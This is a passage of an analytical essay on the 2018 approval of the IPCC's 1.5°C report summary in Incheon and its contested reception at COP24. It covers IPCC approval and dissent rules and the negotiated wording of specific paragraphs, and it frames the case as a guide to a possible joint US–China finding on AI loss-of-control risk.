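# Approving a scientific summary and accepting it politically: the 2018 dispute over the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and what it implies for a joint US–China finding on AI risk

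## The report, the two bodies that handled it, and the question it raises for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, or the Panel) is a body of 195 member governments that commissions and approves assessments of published climate science. On 6 October 2018, in Incheon, South Korea, its members finished agreeing, line by line, the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming and what it would take to limit warming to that level. On 8 December, governments meeting in Katowice, Poland, this time as parties to the UN's climate treaty, could not agree to "welcome" the report, though its findings had not changed. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it.

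Calling these "the same governments" slightly simplifies the matter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-48)* (2018), the record of a service that reports on UN environmental talks, counts over 130 countries in Incheon, out of 195 members. The Panel decides by consensus, without a vote, so agreement meant that nobody in the room sustained a formal objection, not that all 195 governments said yes. But the American and Saudi delegations took part in the line-by-line work, let the summary through in October, and then refused to "welcome" the report in December, so the puzzle is real for them.

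### A scientific body and a treaty

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists, whom the Panel does not pay, review the literature to identify what it supports, where experts disagree and where more research is needed. About a dozen permanent staff run the secretariat, according to IPCC (2018). Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and adaptation to it, and mitigation, which mainly means cutting emissions. Governments settle a report's scope and outline, comment on drafts, and approve the wording of its summary at the end. The Panel describes its assessments in IPCC (2024) as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that authors may discuss what a given response would imply but do not tell policymakers which one to choose.

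The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a treaty, adopted in 1992, that commits states to tackling dangerous human interference with the climate. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) calls it the main way nations negotiate, monitor and enforce agreements on warming. "Enforce" is too strong a word, because countries choose their own pledges under the convention's 2015 Paris Agreement. The parties meet once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and the Katowice meeting was COP24. The dispute over the word "welcome" broke out there in SBSTA, the convention's standing body for scientific and technological advice, which handles the scientific items on the agenda.

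Nearly every state belongs to both bodies, though it may send different people to each. IPCC sessions draw officials and experts from ministries, agencies and research institutions, while the COP draws diplomats. For the United States, however, the State Department set out the position in both October and December. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* shows that the position was the same each time, that letting the summary through did not amount to endorsing it. The American case therefore can't be explained by scientifically minded delegates agreeing to something that their foreign ministry later disowned.

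Having two bodies separates the scientific questions from the political ones. How far the sea will rise at 2°C does not depend on who pays for the sea walls, so governments that disagree bitterly about paying may still agree about the rise. If the same meeting settled both, governments would treat every number as a bargaining position. In practice, political disputes still reach the scientific body. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes much of the tension in Incheon to unresolved fights in the UNFCCC, including one that ran through the last night over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement at all.

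The two bodies also differ in what a government must do to leave. President Trump ordered American withdrawal from both on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The treaty requires a year's written notice, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The IPCC has no such procedure because there is no treaty to renounce. A government that wants to leave stops sending delegates, authors and money, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains. The United States had been doing that since March 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since the Panel's founding.

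Panel members therefore take on very little obligation, and approving a sentence there creates no legal duty. "Welcoming" a report under the UNFCCC would not have created one either, but the delegations fought over the word because it would have appeared in a text from the body that also deals with pledges and money.

### Who asked for the report

At their conference in Paris in December 2015, the parties to the UNFCCC invited the IPCC to provide a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and the related emission pathways. IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C* traces the mandate to paragraph 21 of the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. The Panel accepted in Nairobi in April 2016 and broadened the report's scope, placing the subject in the context of the global response to climate change,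 sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty.

The pressure behind the request was older and came mostly from small island states. Their alliance commissioned research on a 1.5°C limit in 2008, and the figure first entered a UNFCCC agreement in 2010. Before the Paris Agreement, a two-year dialogue involving more than 70 scientists concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit. It also acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. In 2015, the Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C. Governments knew rather little about what 1.5°C of warming would mean, so they asked the IPCC to find out.

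At COP24, Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said the four objectors were belittling a report "they themselves requested" (Meyer 2018, *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report*). Formally he was right, since all four had been parties to the Paris decision. But a country can join a consensus to request a report simply by not blocking the request. Also, Barack Obama's administration joined that consensus, while Donald Trump's received the report. Such changes of government are ordinary, and any scheme that relies on approved findings has to survive them.

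The 91 authors usually credited with the report came from 40 countries. Of these, 74 led the writing and 17 were review editors, who check that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. Another 133 scientists contributed material. The report cites over 6,000 references and received 42,001 review comments: 12,895 on the first draft, 25,476 on the second and 3,630 on the final draft that went to governments. It was the first report that all three working groups produced together, and they finished it 18 months after the lead authors first met.

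Governments had the chance to object in writing before the Incheon meeting, and they sent in more than 3,600 comments on the final draft alone, so the scientific text had not taken them by surprise when the refusal came in Katowice.

### What the summary contains

Governments approved the short Summary for Policymakers (the summary) line by line. The long report it summarizes went through a looser procedure. Two of the summary's findings mattered most in the dispute that followed.

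The approved text of *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) opens with the finding that human activities had already warmed the world by about 1.0°C since pre-industrial times, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.2°C. If warming continued at the current rate, it would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. The report gives this projection "high confidence", a grade on the fixed scale the IPCC uses to rate how well evidence supports a statement.

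The other finding concerns emissions. It comes from model pathways, which are simulated futures for the economy and the energy system. In pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C, or exceed it by less than 0.1°C before coming back ("no or limited overshoot"), CO2 emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. At net zero, removals of CO2 from the air balance remaining human emissions. The middle half of these pathways spans cuts of 40% to 60% by 2030 and net-zero dates from 2045 to 2055. For a limit of 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

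The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming turned out to matter more than many people in climate policy had expected. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic would have a summer without sea ice about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. By 2100, sea level would be about 0.1 metres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and up to 10 million fewer people would face the related risks.

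The finding on emissions is conditional. It describes the rough course that emissions follow if the world is to stay near 1.5°C. This does not imply that any government must aim for 1.5°C, so a minister could agree with every number in the finding and still conclude that the goal is too expensive. A government that wants to keep its distance from the approved text can honestly point out that the finding is conditional.

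### Three things a government may be held to

People may mean quite different things when they say that an approved finding "binds" a government, and the events of 2018 are hard to follow without distinguishing these meanings.

- Non-denial: having approved a finding, the government does not afterwards declare it false or unsupported. Silence is enough to pass.
- Political acceptance: the government states, in a political forum, that it takes the finding as a basis for policy.
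- Action: the government changes what it does because of the finding.

The dispute over "welcome" was about political acceptance. A State Department spokesman told Scientific American that the United States was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but not to welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement". A government can withhold endorsement in this way without denying the findings, at least on paper. The Saudi position is harder to classify. In a statement to reporters in Katowice, the Saudis complained of gaps in the literature on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. They were disputing how complete the assessment was, without contradicting any particular number in it. That probably still falls short of denial, though only just.

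The test of non-denial also depends on who speaks for a government. Meyer pointed out that Trump did not accept the climate findings of scientists in his own federal agencies. If a delegation keeps quiet about a finding while its president ridicules the whole subject, the delegation's silence does not seem enough for the government to pass.

The three can occur separately. Governments often accept findings and fail to act on them. Countries make pledges under the Paris Agreement, yet global emissions continue to rise each year, as AP observes. Governments can also act without accepting a finding in any forum. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that nothing prevents a future American president from adopting aggressive climate policy from outside the treaties. Action is the hardest of the three to attribute to a finding, because governments build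 wind farms and close coal plants for many reasons. Showing that the finding contributed requires specific evidence, such as a law that cites it or a court ruling that holds the government to it.

None of this involves legal force. "Political binding" here means that approving a finding makes it harder for a government to deny, ignore or act against it later. How much harder can vary, so the refusal in Katowice does not by itself show that approval in Incheon was worthless. It shows that approval did not make refusing political acceptance hard enough to deter four governments.

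### Why the case matters for AI

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot reliably correct or stop. One proposal for getting the United States and China to both recognize this risk is a finding that both governments approve. Once a government had agreed to the wording, it would find it awkward to dismiss the risk later as a pretext its rival was using to slow it down. Officials in either country could also quote the agreed wording to their superiors.

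The 1.5°C report is a useful case for judging this hope because both governments took part in it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the American and Chinese delegations in Incheon backed the same Saudi request for a general statement on the state of knowledge and its gaps. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) names the governments and groups that urged "welcoming" the report and those that resisted, but does not name China on either side. Both governments approved the summary, but the United States then publicly declined to endorse it, while China, at least in that session, stayed out of the argument.

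A joint US–China finding on AI would also lack one kind of pressure present in Incheon. According to Scientific American, the Saudis stopped holding up the summary when they faced being singled out as the only country trying to block it. Being the only holdout among more than a hundred delegations is embarrassing, but when only two governments are negotiating, either can refuse without being outnumbered.

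## What governments agree to when they approve a summary

Every government at an IPCC session can object to any sentence and ask to have its objection recorded, so a lone holdout stands out. Under the same rules, a government that lets a sentence through has agreed to less than press accounts often suggest. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a story from the news agency AWP, describes approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognize, which goes further than anything in the Panel's rules.

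### From the outline to the final session

IPCC (2013), Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, sets the rules for reports. A report normally begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organizations and members of the Bureau (the elected officers who steer the Panel's work) nominate participants. The Bureau of the relevant working group selects from the nominees, and those selected draft an outline. The Panel, meaning the governments in plenary, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

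Governments therefore influence the report before drafting begins. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), which draws on interviews and observation of sessions, traces a bitter 2014 fight over country groupings to the chapter headings and bullet points of the outline.

The working group's Bureau also selects the authors, partly from lists that governments and observer organizations supply. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft for information only. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review the second draft and an early version of the summary. Each government sends back one combined set of comments. The working group's co-chairs are formally responsible for drafting the summary, and they recruit chapter authors to help.

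After another revision, governments get a last round of written comments on the final draft of the summary. IPCC (2011) wrote this round into the rules to match what the Panel was already doing. The authors can see from the comments where disputes will arise. Before the 2014 session on mitigation, for example, the Chinese government complained that the draft highlighted recent global emissions and neglected historical emissions per head. Another objection, which Hughes places on the developed countries' side, was that the draft left out the role of Asian coal in driving up emissions.

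Delegates to the working group then go through the summary line by line, usually over about five days, with the text projected on a screen. When a paragraph comes up, its authors join the chair on the podium, explain the evidence behind it and respond to proposed changes. If delegates cannot agree on a sentence, the governments concerned and the authors move to a smaller meeting, called a contact group or, when it is less formal, a huddle. Delegates sometimes send a photo of the new wording to their capitals or phone a minister for instructions, so people much more senior than the delegates consider at least some of the text.

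The working group also accepts the full report. Finally, the Panel reviews the result, notes any substantial disagreements and formally accepts it. The Panel cannot change the summary at this stage, because every government could take part in the session that approved it.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Appendix A, section 2, defines three procedures:

- Approval, for summaries, signifies that the material has been "subject to detailed, line by line discussion and agreement".
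- Adoption is "a process of endorsement section by section (and not line by line)". The Panel uses it for the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which draws together several other reports, and for the overview chapters of its guides to compiling national greenhouse gas inventories.
- Acceptance in the IPCC sense, for full reports, signifies that the material has not gone through line-by-line agreement but nevertheless presents "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter".

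A special report such as the one on 1.5°C needs its summary approved and its chapters accepted, in the IPCC sense of the word. The rules require the cover of the full report to describe it as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

These definitions mostly describe procedure. Section 4.4 comes closer to stating what governments agree to when they approve a summary, which is that it is "consistent with the factual material" in the full report. For example, a government that approves the sentence attributing about 1.0°C of warming to human activities agrees that the chapters support that sentence. The quality of the chapters is a matter for acceptance in the IPCC sense, and even then governments vouch only that the report presents a fair view of its subject. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content.

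A government that took part in both steps will find it hard to argue later that the summary misrepresents the report, or that the report was one-sided. It can still consistently say that it draws different conclusions from the same evidence, or that its policy will rest on other considerations. The rules do not commit it to hold a finding as its own view, repeat it in another forum or act on it. A promise to act would in any case conflict with Principle 2 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work, IPCC (2013), under which reports "should be neutral with respect to policy".

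The State Department and the IPCC use the word "endorsement" differently. The department declined to "welcome" the 1.5°C report because that would denote endorsement, as though approval had involved none. In the Panel's vocabulary, however, approval, adoption and acceptance are all levels of formal endorsement. According to an IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024, member governments endorse a report at the end of the process and thereby acknowledge a "definitive assessment" developed under the Panel's procedures. By that usage, the United States had already taken part in endorsing the report. But the endorsement applies to the assessment as a whole, and it would be a stretch to read it as a national position on each finding.

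It is also unclear how many governments have agreed to the reports. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) describes them as approved by every member state. Hughes counted an average of 111 governments at the sessions that approved the Synthesis Reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of those sessions, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not sit in two contact groups at once. She estimates that about 30 governments are really active. Malak Al Nory, a Bureau member who had earlier led the Saudi delegation, objected in written comments published by IPCC (2026) that the rules set no minimum attendance for approving a report. A government that stayed away could reasonably say that it never agreed to the text, but the United States and China could not say this about the 1.5°C report, because both took part in the Incheon session.

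### What authors can refuse

Under section 4.4, the coordinating lead authors, who are in charge of the chapters, "should be consulted" to ensure that the summary is fully consistent with the report, but this gives them no veto. In practice they have more power than the rule gives them. Hughes describes them as the designated judges of whether a proposed change fits the underlying chapters, and a delegate who wants a change has to argue from the assessment itself or from the rules of procedure.

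Delegates do not always respect this role. During the approval of a 1995 summary, the lead author Ben Santer lost his temper with Mohammad Al Sabban, the head of the Saudi delegation, who was reopening text that a contact group had settled without him. Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

Authors can usually block a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they have much less power to keep one that their chapters support. If governments cannot agree on a sentence and time is running out, it is cut. The summary remains consistent with the report because it no longer mentions the point.

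This happened to the summary on mitigation in 2014. The draft showed emissions for countries grouped by income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and some developing countries with growing economies wanted to keep the older division between developed and developing countries, which put the duty to cut emissions on the former. A contact group met over three days but could not reach agreement, and four figures and all the related paragraphs were removed. The authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, along with an account of the dispute. Robert Stavins, who had drafted a section on international cooperation that lost much of its content, posted the missing text on his blog. Hughes considers such protests largely symbolic, since they did not restore the material to the approved text.

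Approved wording can also lead to changes in the chapters. Once the working group or the Panel has accepted the full report, the authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to match the summary. They must list the changes made to match the summary in writing, so readers can at least see what changed.

### How the Panel handles dissent

Principle 10 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work requires the Panel and its working groups to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they cannot reach consensus on a procedural issue, they follow the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the Panel's two parent bodies. If they cannot reach consensus on approving, adopting or accepting a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences over science, technology or economics go in the document itself, as appropriate,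 and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session.

A dissenting government can therefore be named in a footnote, though it may be reluctant to be. In the 1995 dispute with Santer, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named. A government's silence also has some meaning, because the government could have asked for a footnote to dissociate itself formally from the sentence. A milder option is to leave the text alone and state reservations to the meeting, as the United States did in Incheon.

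Governments disagree about whether a summary can be approved over a sustained objection. Principle 10 seems to assume that it can, since there would be little point in recording a differing view in a document that had failed. In submissions collected by IPCC (2026), India said that without consensus there can be no approval and no report. It also asked the Panel to write down that "all decisions shall be taken only with consensus", which suggests that the present text leaves room for doubt. Saudi Arabia saw no gap in the rules and wanted delegates to keep talking, or to defer the matter, until they agreed. Şiir Kilkiş, a member of the Bureau, disagreed, calling the lack of any plan for a failed approval session a "void". The United Kingdom wanted to formalize voting, but only on procedural questions.

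The Panel's recent conduct is closer to the Indian and Saudi position. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments failed at six in-person meetings in a row to settle both the budget and the publication dates of the next assessment. At a virtual session in December 2026, they agreed the budget and put off the dates again. A timetable looks like the kind of procedural question for which Principle 10 offers a way to resolve a deadlock, yet governments have kept deferring it.

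The rules that applied in 2018 are still in force. The Panel last amended the Principles in 2013, and last changed an appendix in 2022, when it revised the rules for electing the Bureau. It is supposed to review the Principles every five years, but the pandemic stopped the review due in 2020. IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026) records that in March 2026 governments agreed only to consider the review at future sessions. They then suspended their October session because they could not agree on the timetable, and the agenda of the resumed session covered only the work plan and the budget, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026).

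### Why let governments into the text at all

The Panel argues in its fact sheet that questioning by the people who will use a summary makes its statements clearer and more direct, and that government endorsement supports the report's authority. Reuters also cites this endorsement as one reason governments take the reports seriously. According to this ownership argument, a minister could dismiss a summary delivered without government approval as someone else's opinion, but would find that harder if the minister's own officials had spent a week on the wording.

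Another argument for government approval is fairness. According to Hughes, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted summaries in the last two completed assessment cycles, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34%. Governments with few scientists on the author teams can influence the text at the approval session instead. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the recorded interventions on the three working group summaries of the latest cycle. They often supported the authors, which suggests that government involvement can protect a finding as well as weaken it.

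The opposing argument is that governments dilute what the scientists wrote. Stavins reported that in closed contact groups delegates "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Governments have also proposed smaller edits. At a 2007 session, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that human greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. In 2022, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, which would have limited those sentences to emissions without carbon capture.

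Dilution is difficult to measure, and length is a poor guide to it. Hughes cites Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), who found that summaries grew by 17–53% during the fourth and fifth assessments. The latest summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted a document too long to circulate widely. But governments ask for examples, explanations and additional findings as well as caveats, and by Hughes's account most interventions replace words or reorder sentences, sometimes for the better. The cuts of 2014, probably the most serious documented loss, made the text shorter. The evidence for dilution therefore comes mainly from particular episodes, which are convincing for findings that divide responsibility between countries but much less so for findings on the physical climate.

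Ownership and dilution also have a common cause. Governments fight hardest over sentences that they expect to come up again later. In 2014, opponents of the income categories openly worried that policymakers would draw on the summary in the coming negotiations. Delegations are unlikely to spend three days on wording that they think won't affect them, so the fights are some evidence that approved text has political force. Unfortunately, this also means that governments will try hardest to remove the sentences most likely to constrain them.

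### An assessment without an agreed summary

In 2025 governments failed to agree on any summary for the seventh Global Environment Outlook, a large assessment of the state of the world's environment. The series is produced by the UN Environment Programme, one of the Panel's two parent bodies. According to press accounts, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia were among the objectors, and fossil fuels and plastics were major points of dispute. The programme still published the full report in December 2025.

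The scientists kept their chapters, so the outcome was in one respect milder than under India's reading of the IPCC rules, which would have left no report. But no wording remained that an official could quote back to a government as something it had agreed to. The objectors were in a more comfortable position than at Katowice, because this time they had approved nothing and had no earlier agreement to explain away.

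## How the 1.5°C summary was approved in Incheon

Governments had planned to finish in Incheon on Friday 5 October 2018 but finished on Saturday afternoon, 22 hours late according to *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018). The first dispute was over the draft. Governments had commented on a version dated 4 June, and many had prepared their positions around it. Late on 30 September, the evening before the session, the IPCC issued a new version that took those comments into account. On Monday Saudi Arabia complained about the short notice, with support from India, Egypt, Pakistan and others. Delegates agreed to work from a projected copy with tracked changes, which the report's authors would explain as they went.

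Also on the first day, delegates discussed Saudi Arabia's request, backed by the United States and China, for a general paragraph in the introduction on gaps in knowledge. The European Union replied that the Panel cannot assess a subject on which no literature exists, and Saint Lucia pointed to the 6,000 studies the report had surveyed. Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on mitigation, instead proposed a single sentence stating that the summary identifies knowledge gaps section by section. Delegates accepted it with small changes.

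Four passages show how the rest of the week went. The IPCC restricts the draft summary and the governments' comments to authorised users, so comparing drafts with the approved text depends on people who followed the session. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) prints several paragraphs of the 30 September draft beside the approved versions. Bose and Raman wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that broadly sides with developing countries, and relied on unnamed delegates for what happened in closed meetings, so their account is more useful on wording than on motives. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives less of the wording but names most of the governments that spoke in plenary.

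### The carbon budget (C1.3)

A carbon budget is the total amount of CO2 that people can emit while keeping warming to a given level, and the remaining budget is the part not yet emitted. Choosing which to emphasize is political, because emphasizing the remaining budget frames the problem as how to share future emissions, while the total also shows how much has already been emitted, much of it by countries that industrialized early.

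The draft paragraph that Bose and Raman quote gave only the remaining carbon budget. From the start of 2018, people could emit 580 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 420 billion tonnes for a 66% chance. With a different measure of global temperature, these figures were 770 and 570 billion tonnes.

India wanted the paragraph to start with the total. It also complained that the draft gave no figure for past emissions, and other developing countries suspected an attempt to shift attention to recent decades. The United States wondered whether a carbon budget was a useful approach compared with describing different emission pathways. It asked for the full range of values in the literature and for a 2°C budget alongside the 1.5°C one. China joined the United States in questioning the scenarios and uncertainties behind the numbers, and joined Grenada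 and Togo in pointing out inconsistencies between this part of the summary and the underlying chapter.

A contact group led by France and the Marshall Islands worked on the text on Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to Bose and Raman, delegates asked the authors for the total carbon budget and the share that past emissions had used. The authors first replied that this "was not possible". Under pressure, the lead author conceded that calculating both numbers was possible, but said the chapters contained no such calculation. The approved text therefore states that a total carbon budget has a "clear scientific basis" and that the report did not assess it.

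India still got part of what it wanted. The approved paragraph opens with the need to stay "within a total carbon budget" and reports that emissions up to the end of 2017 had used up about 2,200 billion tonnes of it, plus or minus 320 billion. All four figures for the remaining budget were left unchanged. Adding 2,200 to the remaining 580 shows that past emissions account for nearly four-fifths of the total, the kind of figure the authors declined to supply. India and Germany had also asked for a statement that the budget would run out within 10 to 15 years at current rates. The authors were reluctant, and the approved text omits this too, but it gives current emissions as 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, remaining budgets of 420 and 580 billion tonnes would last 10 years and about 14 years.

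One delegate told Bose and Raman that the authors had set out to erase the role of historical emissions. It seems at least as likely that they left a total carbon budget out of the summary because the underlying chapters didn't contain one.

The approved paragraph also itemizes the uncertainties. The response of the climate to emissions could shift the remaining budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, and uncertainty about past warming could shift it by another 250 billion. These amounts are very large compared with a budget of 420 billion, and a government that wanted to set the budget aside could cite them. It isn't clear that either the United States or China was responsible for including them, because the approved paragraph merges the draft paragraph they questioned with two others, and the figures may have come from those two.

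### Equity and international cooperation (D7.3–D7.4)

In the draft, international cooperation "can support" climate action in developing countries by giving them access to finance and technology. China, supported by India, proposed saying that cooperation "is critical". The approved wording was "a critical enabler".

The neighbouring paragraph was about "collective efforts" to limit warming, and China asked what the phrase meant. The draft paragraph did not mention equity. In a huddle, China led a group, including the Maldives, Egypt and Pakistan, that wanted to add the "principle of equity and fairness". The United States answered that the summary could not include anything absent from the underlying report, and that nothing in the report showed that reaching 1.5°C required finance and technology. Egypt then pointed to passages on equity, finance and technology transfer in the chapters and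 in the technical summary, a longer and more specialized digest of the report.

The American delegation then changed its argument. It proposed "equity and effectiveness" instead, on the grounds that equity and fairness mean the same thing. It also said it did not want wording that others might cite at the UNFCCC as proof that science supported a principle of equity, though it was happy to debate such principles "in their proper place". Bose and Raman report that the group settled on "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness" after more than seven hours.

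China got the stronger verb, and the United States kept out the words "principle" and "fairness". The authors also kept the phrase "access to" finance. Zambia had remarked that the UNFCCC uses the word "providing", and India later asked why the text didn't say "provision". An author replied that "access to" reflected the literature more accurately. The difference matters in the negotiations because "provision" implies that someone has to provide the money.

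In objecting, the American delegation assumed that other governments would quote the approved text in the treaty talks, and thought this would matter enough to justify most of a working day spent on a few words. That is hard to reconcile with its statement at the end of the session, in which it played down what approving the summary meant.

### Investment (D5.3)

In the draft of this paragraph, average annual investment in low-carbon energy technologies and energy efficiency would double over the next two decades, while investment in extracting and converting fossil fuels would fall by about 25%. Delegates discussed the text in a huddle on Saturday morning, and that afternoon the plenary accepted a version without either figure. The approved paragraph gives only the total investment the energy system needs, about $2.4 trillion a year between 2016 and 2035, or roughly 2.5% of world GDP, without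 showing which investments would grow and which would shrink.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the government that asked for the cut, and the published accounts do not settle which one it was. Saudi Arabia is one possibility, because it opposed naming specific policies such as carbon pricing and fossil fuel subsidies in another paragraph and got more general language there. But other governments had similar concerns. In a contact group on a related paragraph, one unnamed country objected to describing the 1.5°C pathways as "redistributing" global energy investment. The United States, Egypt, Pakistan and Estonia also joined Saudi Arabia in opposing a sentence about coal because it singled out one fuel.

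Delegates resolved the dispute about coal differently, by adding material. Germany, France, Canada and several others wanted to restore a description of how steeply coal use falls in the 1.5°C pathways. After France pressed the point again, the United States asked for similar descriptions of other energy sources. The approved text includes the finding on coal and also covers natural gas, renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels with carbon capture.

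Time may partly explain the difference. Delegates reached the coal paragraph on Thursday, with two days left. They reached the investment paragraph when the session was already running late and the whole summary was at risk, and deleting two numbers is faster than negotiating a balanced list. There is no record of the authors refusing the cut. They usually refuse changes that are inconsistent with the chapters, but the shorter paragraph was still consistent with them.

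Saudi Arabia had meanwhile obtained two new paragraphs on costs. One gives the average investment for mitigation in the energy sector as about $900 billion a year from 2015 to 2050. The other states that marginal abatement costs, the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions, are roughly three to four times higher for 1.5°C than for 2°C. Several countries asked for the text to explain that high marginal costs do not necessarily imply high total costs, but the approved paragraph notes only that the literature distinguishes between the two. Delegates had good reasons to want cost information in a document for policymakers, but the approved text gives more information about the cost of the transition than about how far investment in fossil fuels would fall.

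### National pledges and the last-day deadlock (D1)

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a pledge called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The draft of paragraph D1 amounted to a judgment on the combined pledges of every government in the room. It stated that "current NDCs submitted under the Paris Agreement" would lead to greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 52–58 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2030. These pledges would not limit warming to 1.5°C, even if countries made very challenging cuts after 2030.

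Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, opposed any reference to NDCs when the paragraph came up on Friday. They argued that NDCs lay outside the report's mandate and agreed outline, and were only potential commitments, some conditional on financial support. Saudi Arabia also called the reference policy-prescriptive. The European Union replied that the outline required an assessment of how fast countries were acting relative to the 1.5°C goal, and that policymakers would expect one. The Netherlands said the text was relevant to policy without prescribing it. Trinidad and Tobago and other small islands considered this part of the summary critically important.

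In a contact group, the report's authors offered a paraphrase that avoided the term NDC. Two countries rejected it because it still mentioned "ambitions submitted under the Paris Agreement", which made its subject obvious. They were right that the paraphrase did not change the substance. This left the Paris Agreement itself still in dispute.

When the paraphrase reached the plenary on Saturday, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador objected to naming the Paris Agreement, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Marshall Islands, Belgium, Grenada and France wanted the explicit reference to NDCs back. Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the United States or China on either side. According to BSS/AFP (2018), the chair of the meeting told delegates that "the report hangs in the balance" before calling the vice-chairs into emergency talks.

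Skea then invoked the rules on dissent. He judged that most of the room favoured the contact group's text, which mentioned the Paris Agreement but not NDCs, and proposed accepting it. Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked for their opposition to be recorded in the session report, and the paragraph was approved on that basis. The chairs handled paragraph D1.1, which raised the same issue, in the same way. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that exhausted delegates were turning to rulebooks they had never opened before.

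The approved text refers to "current nationally stated mitigation ambitions as submitted under the Paris Agreement". It keeps the draft's range of 52–58 billion tonnes, its conclusion about 1.5°C, and the confidence levels attached to both. The new wording is clumsier, and read literally it states that "estimates" of emissions would lead to emissions. But the deadlock that nearly prevented the summary's approval was about what to call the national pledges, and the finding that they fall short did not change.

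### Whether Saudi Arabia withdrew

Press accounts describe the end of the deadlock as a Saudi retreat. *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (Hood 2018) quotes a participant as saying that Saudi Arabia withdrew its "blockage" when the meeting was about to record its objection in a footnote. The participant called the standoff "a game of chicken" and said the Saudis had blinked first. An IPCC spokesman had said the week before that governments rarely want "their name on the bottom of the page with an asterisk".

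This appears to contradict Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports that Saudi Arabia kept its objection and had it recorded. Both the participant's account and the Bulletin's can be true if Saudi Arabia stopped blocking the passage but still objected to it. Saudi Arabia avoided a footnote in the summary and instead got a statement in the report of the meeting. The statement supports this reading, because in it Saudi Arabia presented its disagreement "as a condition for our acceptance" of the summary.

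It is less clear how real the threat of a footnote was. Saudi Arabia was disputing the mandate, which is a procedural matter, so under the Panel's rules its objection arguably belonged in the meeting report from the start. The chairs may have threatened a footnote anyway, or the participant may have described the choice more dramatically than the chairs did. The press version also leaves out Egypt, which recorded its own position, and so makes Saudi Arabia seem more isolated than it was.

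Recording its objection in the meeting report instead of a footnote made a considerable difference to Saudi Arabia. A footnote would have appeared in every copy of the page. The meeting report is a separate document, and the IPCC's list of papers for the session dates it 21 May 2019, more than seven months after the approved summary. Few people who read the sentence about national pledges will see the objection to it.

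The episode is also a weak precedent on whether a summary can be approved over a sustained objection. Skea proposed a text that two governments opposed, and it stood, but both governments let it pass once they had a promise that their views would go on record. Saudi Arabia stopped short of an outright refusal, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

### The closing statements

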